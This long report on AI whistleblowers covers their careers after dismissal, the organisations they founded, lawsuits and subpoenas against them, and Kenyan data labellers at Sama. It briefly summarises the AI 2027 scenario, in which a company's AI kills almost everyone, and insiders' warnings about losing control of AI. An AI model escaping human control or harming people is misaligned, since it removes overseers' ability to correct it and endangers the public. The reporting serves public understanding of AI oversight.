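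Since then, Coxon has campaigned for regulation. He appeared on ABC's political programme *This Week* on 13 September, and on 5 October he testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He told the council that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). No new job has been prominently reported, and he may not want one in the industry.

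One of the bills before the council, which Menin sponsored, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay after a reported violation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The bill would not help someone like Coxon, who reported no violation.

### What the quick returns have in common

Devin Kim was among those who found new work quickly, becoming president of the Center for AI Safety within nine months of losing his job at xAI. By his own account, he had already dealt with the center's founder, Dan Hendrycks, while at xAI, which may have helped him get the post.

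| Person | Left | Later work | Time between | Accusation of leaking or misusing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic | Less than a month | None known |
| Wainwright | OpenAI, June 2024 | Undisclosed organisation | About two months | None known |
| Mitchell | Google, February 2021 | Hugging Face | About six months | Yes |
| Kim | xAI, September 2025 | Center for AI Safety | Less than nine months | None known |
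| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, April 2024 | His own fund | Under a year | Yes |
| Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | Anthropic | Unclear | None known |
| Lemoine | Google, July 2022 | MIMIO.ai | Unclear, there by 2023 | Yes |

Scarce skills are the most obvious thing most of these whistleblowers share, but demand for those skills matters just as much. Béjar also had rare experience, but he was looking for clients during a slump, whereas frontier AI companies were competing for people who could do alignment research. If that demand fell, giving a warning could do much more damage to the same researchers' careers.

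Savings explain less about why these whistleblowers found new jobs. They let someone resign without a job to go to, as Coxon did, and wait for a good offer, but they don't make employers more willing to hire that person. A wealthy researcher may also choose to take longer between jobs, so a gap is weaker evidence of stigma for an AI researcher than for a service engineer like Krupski.

Third, some employers in AI share the whistleblowers' concerns. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, so a complaint that OpenAI neglects safety is unlikely to offend Anthropic's managers. Nonprofits such as METR, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center exist to study the dangers that the whistleblowers describe. A Tesla engineer who worries about driver-assistance software has few such employers to turn to. However, these nonprofits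 are small and depend on few donors, so they could not hire a large group of dismissed staff.

Being accused of mishandling information seems to affect where whistleblowers go next more than whether they find work. Google or OpenAI accused Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and Lemoine of this, and all three found other work, but none went to another frontier AI company. Leike, Saunders and Ziegler faced no such public accusation, and all three work or have worked at Anthropic. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, and Mitchell may have preferred Hugging Face. The difference is still a bad sign for Korbak, Balesni and Wang, whom OpenAI has publicly accused of the same kind of breach. If another frontier company hires one of them, that would be good evidence that such an accusation doesn't always prevent someone from working at one.

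Saunders also shows that a warning can be specific without revealing much sensitive information. He told senators that, for long periods, hundreds of engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This was far more damaging than anything in the Right to Warn letter, but he was telling Congress about a past weakness and didn't explain how to exploit it.

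### AI safety researchers as a protected minority

These careers suggest that AI safety researchers may be unusual among whistleblowers in being able to say things that would end other people's careers. The reaction to Coxon's post gives this some support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees at AI companies were more worried. There are no reports that Anthropic punished either of them.

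But Hubinger and Marks were expressing views close to those of their chief executive, Amodei, who had long warned about catastrophic risks and was about to call for a slowdown himself. Their posts show that Anthropic tolerates staff who say publicly that AI is dangerous and that the company has not solved the problem, but not how it would treat someone who published evidence that it had broken its own safety rules.

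Working on safety did not protect Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Balesni and Wang from being dismissed by OpenAI. The company denies that their concerns were the reason. Even if that is true, their work with outsiders may have exposed them to accusations that other engineers would never face. Employees who keep their jobs may still have their concerns ignored. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives disregarded employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

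California's SB 53 gives special protections to safety staff, which probably would not have covered Coxon, a pretraining researcher. The law is too new to explain any of the quick returns, most of which happened before it took effect.

AI whistleblowers' protection comes mainly from the job market, which makes a dismissal easier to recover from but no less likely. This protection depends on having skills that a sympathetic employer wants, so a data labeller or an office manager who saw the same danger would have much less of it. The known cases also make it look stronger than it is, because a safety researcher who joins Anthropic is easy to find, while one who gave up and left the field may never be recorded.

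### Moving to a competitor

California law makes it easy for an AI whistleblower to join a rival, because it does not enforce agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. British courts can enforce such agreements, and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in Britain, has reportedly used them to keep some staff there from joining competitors for up to a year. A DeepMind researcher in London could therefore face a long wait that an OpenAI researcher in San Francisco would not, even if no employer had blacklisted them.

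Competition between AI companies can weaken retaliation, because OpenAI's managers know that a good researcher they drive out may join Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. Critics of Anthropic benefit less because they would find it harder to name a safer competitor. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic when he concluded that the race between them was the problem, and joining a third frontier company would be unlikely to solve it.

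When a whistleblower joins a competitor, people may also suspect that the warning was meant to help that competitor or to get a job there. This suspicion is easiest to raise against Leike, who joined Anthropic within weeks of criticising OpenAI. But he gave up a senior post at OpenAI and could probably have joined Anthropic without criticising anyone. We should expect sincere critics to make such moves too, because people who think a company is reckless will naturally prefer to work for one they consider more careful.

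The effect on later criticism is a better reason for concern. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic has confidentiality duties to both companies and usually receives equity in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to keep criticising OpenAI and say less about Anthropic. The last public advocacy that AIWI lists for Saunders is his Senate testimony in September 2024. He may simply have returned to research, but the public has one fewer independent former insider to question. Coxon pointed to the same conflict of interest when he told Mills that he had left before his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

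## Organisations founded by whistleblowers

After Saunders joined Anthropic, he had reasons not to criticise it. Timnit Gebru, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jack Poulson avoided this problem by starting research organisations after they left Google or OpenAI. Frances Haugen and Ifeoma Ozoma also founded organisations, although Haugen's disclosures were mostly about social media and Ozoma's were about discrimination at work. Founders can criticise any company, but they have to find funding for their work.

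### From leaving a company to running an organisation

A well-publicised departure makes it easier to raise money. About 7,000 people, including some 2,700 Google employees, signed a letter protesting against Gebru's dismissal, according to AIWI's *Timnit Gebru*, so foundations already knew of her a year later. A reputation for integrity also helps. In 2025, Neel Nanda made a token donation to Kokotajlo's new group and wrote on its fundraising page that it might get policymakers' attention, partly because of Kokotajlo's "positive reputation as a whistleblower" (Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, 2025). Nanda had signed the Right to Warn letter with Kokotajlo, so he was already sympathetic.

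The founder then needs a legal body that can accept grants. In the United States, this is usually a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may not support election candidates and may do only limited lobbying.

Setting up a charity takes time, so a new group may begin under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts grants on its behalf. Gebru's institute began under Code for Science and Society, which announced the arrangement in *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that the institute would later become a separate nonprofit. Kokotajlo's group registered its own charity, originally called Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. Ozoma set up a consulting firm, which can fund itself from clients' fees and is not subject to the lobbying limits on charities.

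Most founders also want to do work that no employer would pay for. Google can study the faults of its own translation software, but it has little reason to pay people to argue that small African competitors would serve their languages better. OpenAI employed Kokotajlo to think through possible futures, but it probably wouldn't publish a story in which a company much like itself builds the AI that kills everyone.

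The known cases make founding an organisation look easier than it is, because they leave out whistleblowers who looked for funding and found none.

| Organisation | Founder and start | Known money | Staff | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | Gebru, December 2021 | $3.7 million at launch, then further foundation grants | About six, plus fellows and interns, on an older list | Foundation grants running into 2026 |
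| AI Futures Project | Kokotajlo, 2024 | About $4.5 million announced in September 2025 | Seven | New forecast in November 2026 |
| Tech Inquiry | Poulson and four others, summer 2019 | No total widely reported | Led by Poulson | Defending an appeal in January 2026 |
| Beyond the Screen | Haugen, September 2022 | No total widely reported | Unclear | Little recent public activity |
| Earthseed | Ozoma, by 2021 | Consulting fees | Led by Ozoma | Unclear |

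### Timnit Gebru's research institute

Gebru launched DAIR exactly a year after she lost her job at Google. Its launch statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), describes it as a response to "Big Tech's pervasive influence" on AI. She wanted researchers around the world to be able to choose their own questions, starting from how AI affects their own communities.

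The Washington Post reported that DAIR had $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Open Society and Rockefeller foundations and the Kapor Center. The launch statement names all of these except Rockefeller. Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000 almost four months later, so the foundation may have been the last to settle its grant. Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists its first grant as $1 million, or 27 per cent of the reported total.

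Ford and MacArthur have continued to pay for much of DAIR's work. Ford Foundation's *General Support* lists $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026, and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists $800,000 for 22 months from 2025. Spread evenly, the two grants come to about $1.15 million a year. At a guessed $200,000 per employee, including overheads, that would pay for five or six people.

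DAIR's staff list, which seems to date from about 2023, has roughly that many employees. At least two besides Gebru had worked at Google. The fellows include a former Amazon delivery driver and the lead organiser of Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for people who do small paid tasks online. A frontier AI company would probably not hire either as a researcher. Another fellow uses satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes where people live in South Africa.

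One of DAIR's larger projects is the Huniki Federation, an alliance with African partners building translation and speech tools for languages such as Twi, Amharic and isiZulu. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages*, members have to collect their data ethically. One of them, Lesan, pays speakers of different Tigrinya dialects for their expertise instead of copying text from the web. Gebru, who grew up in Ethiopia, got the idea from the war in Tigray in 2020 and 2021, when social media companies were badly prepared for violent posts in Tigrinya.

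This work follows from her criticism of Google. The paper that led to her dismissal warned that the training data for language models was too large for anyone to check. Huniki's members are trying to build useful models from smaller datasets that people check.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group

Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project in the year he left OpenAI. He had risked his equity in the company to remain free to criticise it. The project aimed to forecast how AI would develop in much more detail than companies or governments usually do.

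Its first large publication was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) that appeared on 3 April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. *AI 2027* describes a fictional American company that automates its own research during 2027. In one ending, the company races a Chinese rival and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

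Readers often took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025, the team added a note saying that when they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. Their median estimates, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July after most of a year's work. It describes what they think governments should do, not what they expect to happen. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

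In the group's newest and much more urgent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The group calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the 2027 scenario.

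Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. The group deserves credit for saying openly that its model was wrong and that it does not yet know why, but the unexplained error is also a reason for caution about the new forecast, which relies heavily on METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

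In 2025, the AI Futures Project had five staff and was looking for $1.9 million to $4.7 million to hire up to five more people and continue until the end of 2026. By September 2025, it had announced $4.49 million in funding. It now lists seven people, including specialists in forecasting, computer chips and press relations.

### Jack Poulson and Google's search engine for China

Poulson's case is the earliest of those AIWI has published. In August 2018, the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly building a search engine for China, codenamed Dragonfly, which would leave out results the Chinese government censored. Poulson was a research scientist in Google's AI division who worked on language processing and recommendation systems. He had not worked on Dragonfly, but he raised objections with managers and resigned at the end of August when their answers did not satisfy him.

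In a September letter, he told a US Senate committee that a prototype would let Google's Chinese partner link people's searches to their phone numbers, which could help the police find anyone who looked up a banned subject. Google had called the project exploratory. In July 2019, one of its executives told senators that the company had ended it.

After he resigned, Poulson attended confidential meetings between technology executives and senior defence and intelligence officials, who treated him as a spokesman for workers opposed to building weapons. He told the South African news site IOL that he was "not quite so sure" he had "any significant impact" on the officials' opinions, but that he had learned who attended such meetings and how they were connected. Exposing those connections became the purpose of Tech Inquiry, according to IOL's *Meet the former Google employee, who is connecting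 the dots*.

At first the group mostly talked to journalists. It then began to collect public records of government contracts and lobbying, and to link them to show which companies supplied which agencies. According to Disruption Network Institute's *Jack Poulson*, this work has focused on facial recognition companies and firms that sell phone location data, and Poulson was starting to add major weapons makers and international arms sales.

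Tech Inquiry also publishes investigations. After one that took a year, Poulson (2023) reported that staff and advisers of a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, were campaigning for a new American intelligence agency that would work from public information. A company that sells cloud computing to the military would have little reason to employ someone to carry out such investigations.

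### Haugen's and Ozoma's organisations

Haugen announced Beyond the Screen in September 2022, a year after the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on the internal Facebook documents she had copied. Its first planned project was a public database of ways large technology companies fail in their duties to users, with possible remedies. Its partners were Common Sense Media, which advises parents about technology, and Project Liberty, which wants people to control their own online data. The database has received far less attention than the documents, and Haugen is still known mainly for her disclosures and testimony.

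Ozoma worked on public policy at Google, Facebook and Pinterest. In 2020, after leaving Pinterest, she accused it of race and sex discrimination and of retaliating against her. This makes her a whistleblower, though not an AI whistleblower. According to Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments*, her firm, Earthseed, advises people and organisations on holding technology companies to account and on health misinformation.

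In 2021 she created the *Tech Worker Handbook*, a free website that explains what workers in any part of the industry should consider before speaking up, including secrecy agreements, digital security and how to deal with journalists. Parts of it are now out of date. Its biographies still describe Meredith Whittaker as a professor at New York University, a job she left for Signal in 2022, and it was written before California's SB 53 changed the law.

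### Devin Kim's post at the Center for AI Safety

Devin Kim, who is suing xAI over his dismissal, leads the Center for AI Safety but did not found it. Dan Hendrycks and a colleague started the nonprofit in 2022. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that Kim would fill the new post of president and Hendrycks would remain executive director. The center is separate from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group founded by Thomas Larsen, who now works with Kokotajlo.

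On the same day, the center set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to advise the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Its director is Isaac Harris, a former naval officer, so Kim does not lead that organisation either.

The announcement describes Kim as an early xAI employee with rare technical experience. It doesn't mention his safety warnings or his dismissal, although he filed his lawsuit a week later. The center may have wanted to stay out of the dispute, or may have chosen him mainly for his skills. Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower helped him raise money, but there is no comparable evidence that Kim's reputation helped him get this job.

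The post does give him a public platform. In October, he testified to the New York City Council, repeating his allegations against xAI and saying that the company had also pressed him to bypass safety features. When asked about his dismissal at the hearing, a SpaceX manager said she did not know about it, according to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026).

### Founding by choice or for lack of a job

None of the five founders is known to have applied for similar jobs at technology companies and been turned down. Gebru told the *Washington Post* that she had been "frustrated for a long time about the incentive structures" in her field, which suggests she was dissatisfied well before Google dismissed her. In The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021), she made the same complaint about leading universities, which she considers closely tied to industry.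 Moving to Stanford would therefore not have solved the problem as she saw it.

Kokotajlo writes on the AI Futures Project's blog that he quit OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" once AGI was near. Before OpenAI, he had worked at two small research nonprofits, AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, so running the AI Futures Project, also a nonprofit, was a return to familiar work. Poulson had taught mathematics at Stanford before joining Google, and The Centre for Investigative Journalism's *Jack Poulson* says that he moved "(back) into the nonprofit sector" afterwards. Haugen had many job offers.

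Founders have reasons to describe starting an organisation as a choice. Donors would rather support someone with a mission than someone who could not find a job, and people who expect to be rejected may never apply. Founders' accounts are therefore weak evidence that companies would have hired them.

The distinction is also less clear in Gebru's case. Google had paid her to study the harms of AI, using its data and computers, until it told her to withdraw a paper. Other companies might have hired her, but she had good reason to doubt that any would let her publish whatever she found. In that sense, DAIR replaced a kind of job that was no longer available to her, even if nobody had blacklisted her.

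### Independence from companies and dependence on donors

Gebru can criticise Google without risking a salary or shares. But if Ford and MacArthur both stopped funding DAIR, she would have to replace about $1.15 million a year. Ford's listed grant was due to end in September 2026. MacArthur has given DAIR $2.25 million since 2023, so its support has lasted longer than many grants do.

A grant's terms matter as well as its size. Ford's 2025 grant and MacArthur's are for general support, which DAIR can spend as it likes. Rockefeller's was for documenting AI's harms to marginalised groups and for more accessible AI research that focuses on people from different backgrounds. DAIR wanted to do this work anyway, but an organisation that depends on grants with a stated purpose may gradually choose its research questions to suit its funders.

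The AI Futures Project relies on fewer donors. It says its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. The fund gave $1.44 million, about a third of the funding the group announced in September 2025, and private donors gave the rest.

Most of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, so although no AI company pays the group, much of its money comes from someone with a stake in one. There is no sign that this has softened the group's conclusions. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to make an automated AI researcher safe, and they called for an industry-wide pause, which would include Anthropic.

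The Signals Network, a whistleblower support group, has donated to Tech Inquiry, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organisations. The Signals Network's disclaimer also appears in Ozoma's handbook. An organisation that helps whistleblowers in general is a natural funder for what they do next, but it also has many other people to support.

Founders also lose their access to confidential information. Kokotajlo no longer sees OpenAI's internal results, and his group's November forecast used a chart that Anthropic had released, METR's estimate, and workers' reports of how much AI helped them. If Anthropic stopped releasing such charts, the group would know less about the company it was trying to forecast. Poulson's method has an advantage because governments must publish many of their contracts, even if the companies object.

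### Lawsuits and subpoenas

An executive who wants to stop a small organisation's work can sue it, forcing it to spend money on lawyers. In 2023, Poulson published a police report about the arrest of a technology company's chief executive, who later sued Poulson, Tech Inquiry, the newsletter service Substack and Amazon's cloud business for $25 million. The articles had appeared in Poulson's own newsletter, but The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes that a copy of the report was also on a website that Tech Inquiry owned.

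A San Francisco judge dismissed the case, according to Gazetteer SF's *Judge tosses SF lawsuit that spurred Streisand Effect for tech exec's arrest*. She applied California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a court quickly end a lawsuit aimed at speech on a public issue and makes the person who sued pay the other side's lawyers. The court awarded about $145,000 for Poulson's legal fees and $40,000 for Tech Inquiry's, according to the minutes in *John Doe vs. Substack, Inc* (2025).

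These sums, only part of what the defendants asked for, give an idea of what it costs to win a lawsuit early. The executive appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents Poulson, reported that it was still asking an appeal court in January 2026 to uphold the dismissal. Without free legal help or a way to recover legal fees, a group of Tech Inquiry's size might have taken the articles down.

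In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had questioned its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence, and it can go to people who aren't being sued. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who also opposed the plan. AIWI's *Case Studies* lists the subpoenas among the company's attempts to deter disclosure.

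One was Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and he suspected the company was using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate supporters of SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog, received a similar demand and said insurers then refused to cover his organisation.

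Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's explanation on X. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups opposing the company and whether they were working with Musk. He described subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit and denied that this one was about SB 53. Encode and the Midas Project both said that Musk did not fund them.

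OpenAI's explanation is reasonable where it concerns money, because Musk owns a competing AI company and a court might well want to know if he was secretly paying for criticism of a rival. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill for a dispute over its own structure. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so possibly risked his career.

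Neither Encode nor the Midas Project was founded by a whistleblower, and no subpoena to the AI Futures Project or DAIR is publicly known. But the AI Futures Project and DAIR, like the Midas Project, have a few staff and donors and would have similar trouble answering one. Calvin's account should also concern whistleblowers who have not founded an organisation, because if OpenAI can demand a nonprofit's messages with former employees, those employees may hesitate to contact the nonprofit.

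### Evidence of influence

According to AIWI, all six of its named cases affected the company involved, but it counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. The Dragonfly case is one of the stronger ones because Google ended the project. Poulson probably contributed, but The Intercept had already exposed the project, about 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest, and politicians from both parties had attacked it.

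AIWI also says that Haugen significantly influenced the introduction of the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, but both proposals were public before the first stories based on her documents appeared in September 2021. The European Commission proposed its law in December 2020, and the British government published its draft in May 2021. Haugen gave evidence to both parliaments while they were still considering the laws, so she may have affected the final versions.

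In each of these cases, the founder had this influence before starting an organisation. The same is true of Gebru's best-known paper, which she wrote at Google, and of OpenAI's decision to drop its exit agreement after Kokotajlo refused to sign. It is much harder to find a company or government decision that changed because of something DAIR, Tech Inquiry or Beyond the Screen published.

The MacArthur Foundation, which funds DAIR, says that a system from Lesan, a small company, translates Amharic and Tigrinya better than Google's and Microsoft's. The foundation gives no scores or date for the comparison, and large companies' translation has improved quickly. Most of the credit for the system belongs to Lesan rather than DAIR.

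There is good evidence that people in power have paid attention to the AI Futures Project. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. The group reported that about a million people had visited the scenario's website. It also reported running around 35 exercises in which players act out an AI crisis as presidents or chief executives. Two participants said the exercise had made them change their career plans. The group's newsletter had 5,000 subscribers in spring 2025 and now has more than 29,000, according to Kokotajlo's page for it.

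None of this shows that Vance or anyone else made a different decision after reading the scenario. Kokotajlo's forecasts have remained part of the public debate. In late November 2026, he discussed them with the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and Erdil put it at about 20 per cent. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, as Kokotajlo now expects, his warnings will look accurate, but that would not mean that anyone had acted on them.

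Ozoma has the clearest record of changing a law through an organisation she founded. When she spoke out about Pinterest, California already limited the use of secrecy agreements to hide sexual harassment and sex discrimination, but not racial discrimination. Her organisation, Earthseed, became an official sponsor of the Silenced No More Act, which extended those limits to all kinds of workplace discrimination and harassment. California adopted it in October 2021, within about 16 months of her speaking out. The law fixed the specific problem Ozoma had faced, though she shares the credit with the other sponsors and Connie Leyva, the senator who wrote the bill.

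## Data labellers and content moderators who spoke out

Gebru, Kokotajlo and the other founders had worked directly for large technology companies. The people who label data for AI systems, or remove violent posts from social networks, usually work for a contractor, often in a country with low wages. They have no equity to lose, but if they are fired, they can lose their right to stay in the country as well as their pay.

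The best-documented cases come from Nairobi, Kenya, and most involve Sama, a Californian contractor that calls itself an "ethical AI" business. In Nairobi, Sama moderated Facebook posts for Meta from 2019 and labelled text for OpenAI from late 2021.

### How contractors supply the work

A data labeller attaches tags to text, images or video so that a model can learn from the examples. A content moderator decides whether a post breaks a social network's rules. The two jobs overlap because software that detects hate speech learns from examples that people have sorted.

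The chain of employment usually works like this:

1. A technology company pays a contractor for the work, often by the hour.
2. The contractor hires, pays and supervises the workers.
3. The technology company writes the rules for sorting the material and may also supply the software.
4. If the technology company ends the contract, the contractor may have no other work for those employees.

A worker who criticises a contractor's biggest client also puts colleagues' jobs at risk, because losing that client can lead to mass layoffs. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta, its biggest client, had ended a large contract, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026). Workers can also lose their pay without formally losing their jobs. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s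 Content Moderators* describes contractors putting staff "on the bench", where they are suspended without pay but expected to stay available.

Sama presents itself as a better employer than most, with living wages, medical cover and mental health support (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, 2026). *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), a study of three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda, reports "alarming accounts" of low wages and insecurity.

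### Daniel Motaung's petition and dismissal

Motaung was a 27-year-old South African graduate looking for his first job when he answered Sama's advertisement for Zulu speakers in early 2019. He moved to Kenya, where Sama asked him to sign an NDA and only then told him what he would have to watch (Perrigo, 2022, *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*). The first video showed a beheading, according to Context's *Respect African content moderators, says Facebook whistleblower*.

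Payslips showed that foreign moderators took home about $440 a month, or $2.20 an hour, and Kenyans about $1.46 an hour. Sama said it paid moderators three times the Kenyan minimum wage. Workers said the money covered their basic costs but left nothing to save.

In July 2019, Motaung and his colleagues started a WhatsApp group that soon had more than 100 members and called itself the Alliance. He drafted a petition that asked Sama to double everyone's pay, among other things, and threatened a strike if managers did not engage seriously within seven days. He reasoned that Sama could easily replace any one moderator but not all of them within a month, and that Facebook would notice the interruption.

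Sama suspended Motaung and flew two executives from San Francisco to Nairobi. Three members of the Alliance told Perrigo that one of the executives had made them choose between leaving the group and losing their jobs. Sama says the executives came to hear concerns in person and that there was never a strike.

The dismissal letter, dated 20 August 2019, accused Motaung of bullying, harassment and coercion that had put Sama's relationship with Facebook at "great risk". It also mentioned his leading role in the Alliance and his advice to colleagues not to meet managers individually. He says it is ridiculous to suggest that he bullied more than 100 people into signing a petition.

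This letter is unusually good evidence of an employer's motive. In the disputes at Google and OpenAI, the companies mostly cited a breach separate from the warning. Sama wrote about Motaung's organising and the risk to its client in the letter, so it would struggle to argue that neither played any part. Kenyan law forbids dismissing people for planning to join a union. The main open question is whether Motaung also threatened colleagues. Sama told him that some of them had said so, and he suspects that managers pressed them to.

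Motaung then lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave Kenya. He struggled to find work in Pretoria, lost a lot of weight and went back to his family's village. He could not afford a therapist, and because of the NDA he felt unable to tell his relatives what had happened. Poor health and South Africa's very high youth unemployment could explain his difficulty finding work, and there is no sign that employers there rejected him because of the dispute.

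About a year later, Sama dismissed another member of the Alliance, Jason White. He says a manager first offered him two months' salary to stop talking about pay and conditions, and he refused. At the pay shown on the foreign moderators' payslips, that would have been about $1,000 before tax. Sama then accused him of contacting a Facebook employee without permission. He had emailed her what he earned and asked whether she thought Sama was exploiting its staff. His contract therefore prevented him from complaining about the work to Facebook, Sama's client. Sama did not answer Perrigo's questions about White.

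Motaung went public in February 2022, and in May he sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi, alleging human trafficking, union-busting and inadequate mental health support. A month later, the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him from talking to the press, according to an overview of the Kenyan lawsuits by Nothias, a researcher at New York University. About 80 nonprofits publicly supported Motaung.

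### Mophat Okinyi, Richard Mathenge and the work for OpenAI

Motaung complained about conditions at a social network, so he is a borderline AI whistleblower. Okinyi and Mathenge are clearer examples because they worked on ChatGPT's safety filter. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that, to build the filter, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, many describing violence or sexual abuse, and about three dozen workers labelled them. A model learned from the labels to detect similar text, and OpenAI built it into ChatGPT.

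OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also had to cover buildings, benefits and supervisors. Sama and the workers disagree about much else.

| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists |

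OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

The four workers who spoke to Perrigo were anonymous and said the work had scarred them mentally. Okinyi and Mathenge gave interviews under their own names later in 2023. Okinyi told the *Guardian* that he had read up to 700 passages a day, many about sexual violence, and had begun to avoid people. His pregnant wife told him he had changed, and she left him. In July 2023, the two men and two former colleagues asked Kenya's parliament to investigate conditions at Sama. No findings have been widely reported.

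Sama had ended its work for OpenAI more than a year before the workers spoke out, so their disclosures did not cause them to lose it. In February 2022, Sama began collecting images for OpenAI and, by its own account, received instructions that included illegal categories. Staff in East Africa told executives, who stopped the project and cancelled everything else Sama was doing for OpenAI. OpenAI called the request a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. If Sama's account is right, the internal report worked, but it also led to the loss of the other OpenAI work. Sama says it also dismissed people, but for accepting the request without proper checks.

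Four employees said managers had given them another reason for ending the OpenAI work, the article about Facebook's moderators published on 14 February. Three days after it came out, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". Both reasons may have mattered. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost their monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and some lost their jobs. Motaung's disclosure may therefore have reduced the income of workers who had taken no part in it.

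### The moderators' claim that Meta had them blacklisted

In January 2023, Sama announced it would stop all content moderation, and about 260 moderators in Nairobi learned they would lose their jobs. Another contractor, Majorel, took over the work for Meta. In March, 43 moderators sued all three companies, and others soon joined. NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators* put the number of plaintiffs at 184 that June, while other accounts give 183 or 185.

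In *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), the Employment and Labour Relations Court set out two allegations by the moderators. They say the redundancies were a sham, meant to punish them for Motaung's lawsuit. They also say that Meta gave Majorel the work on condition that it hired nobody who had worked for Sama, because those moderators now knew their rights.

The companies' replies appear in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), a case in Kenya's Court of Appeal. Meta said that it had never employed the moderators and had no say in the redundancies. Sama said it was abolishing every moderator's post, so it had not singled anyone out. Majorel said that it alone decided whom to hire, that the moderators were not the only qualified people in the region, and that it had already finished recruiting.

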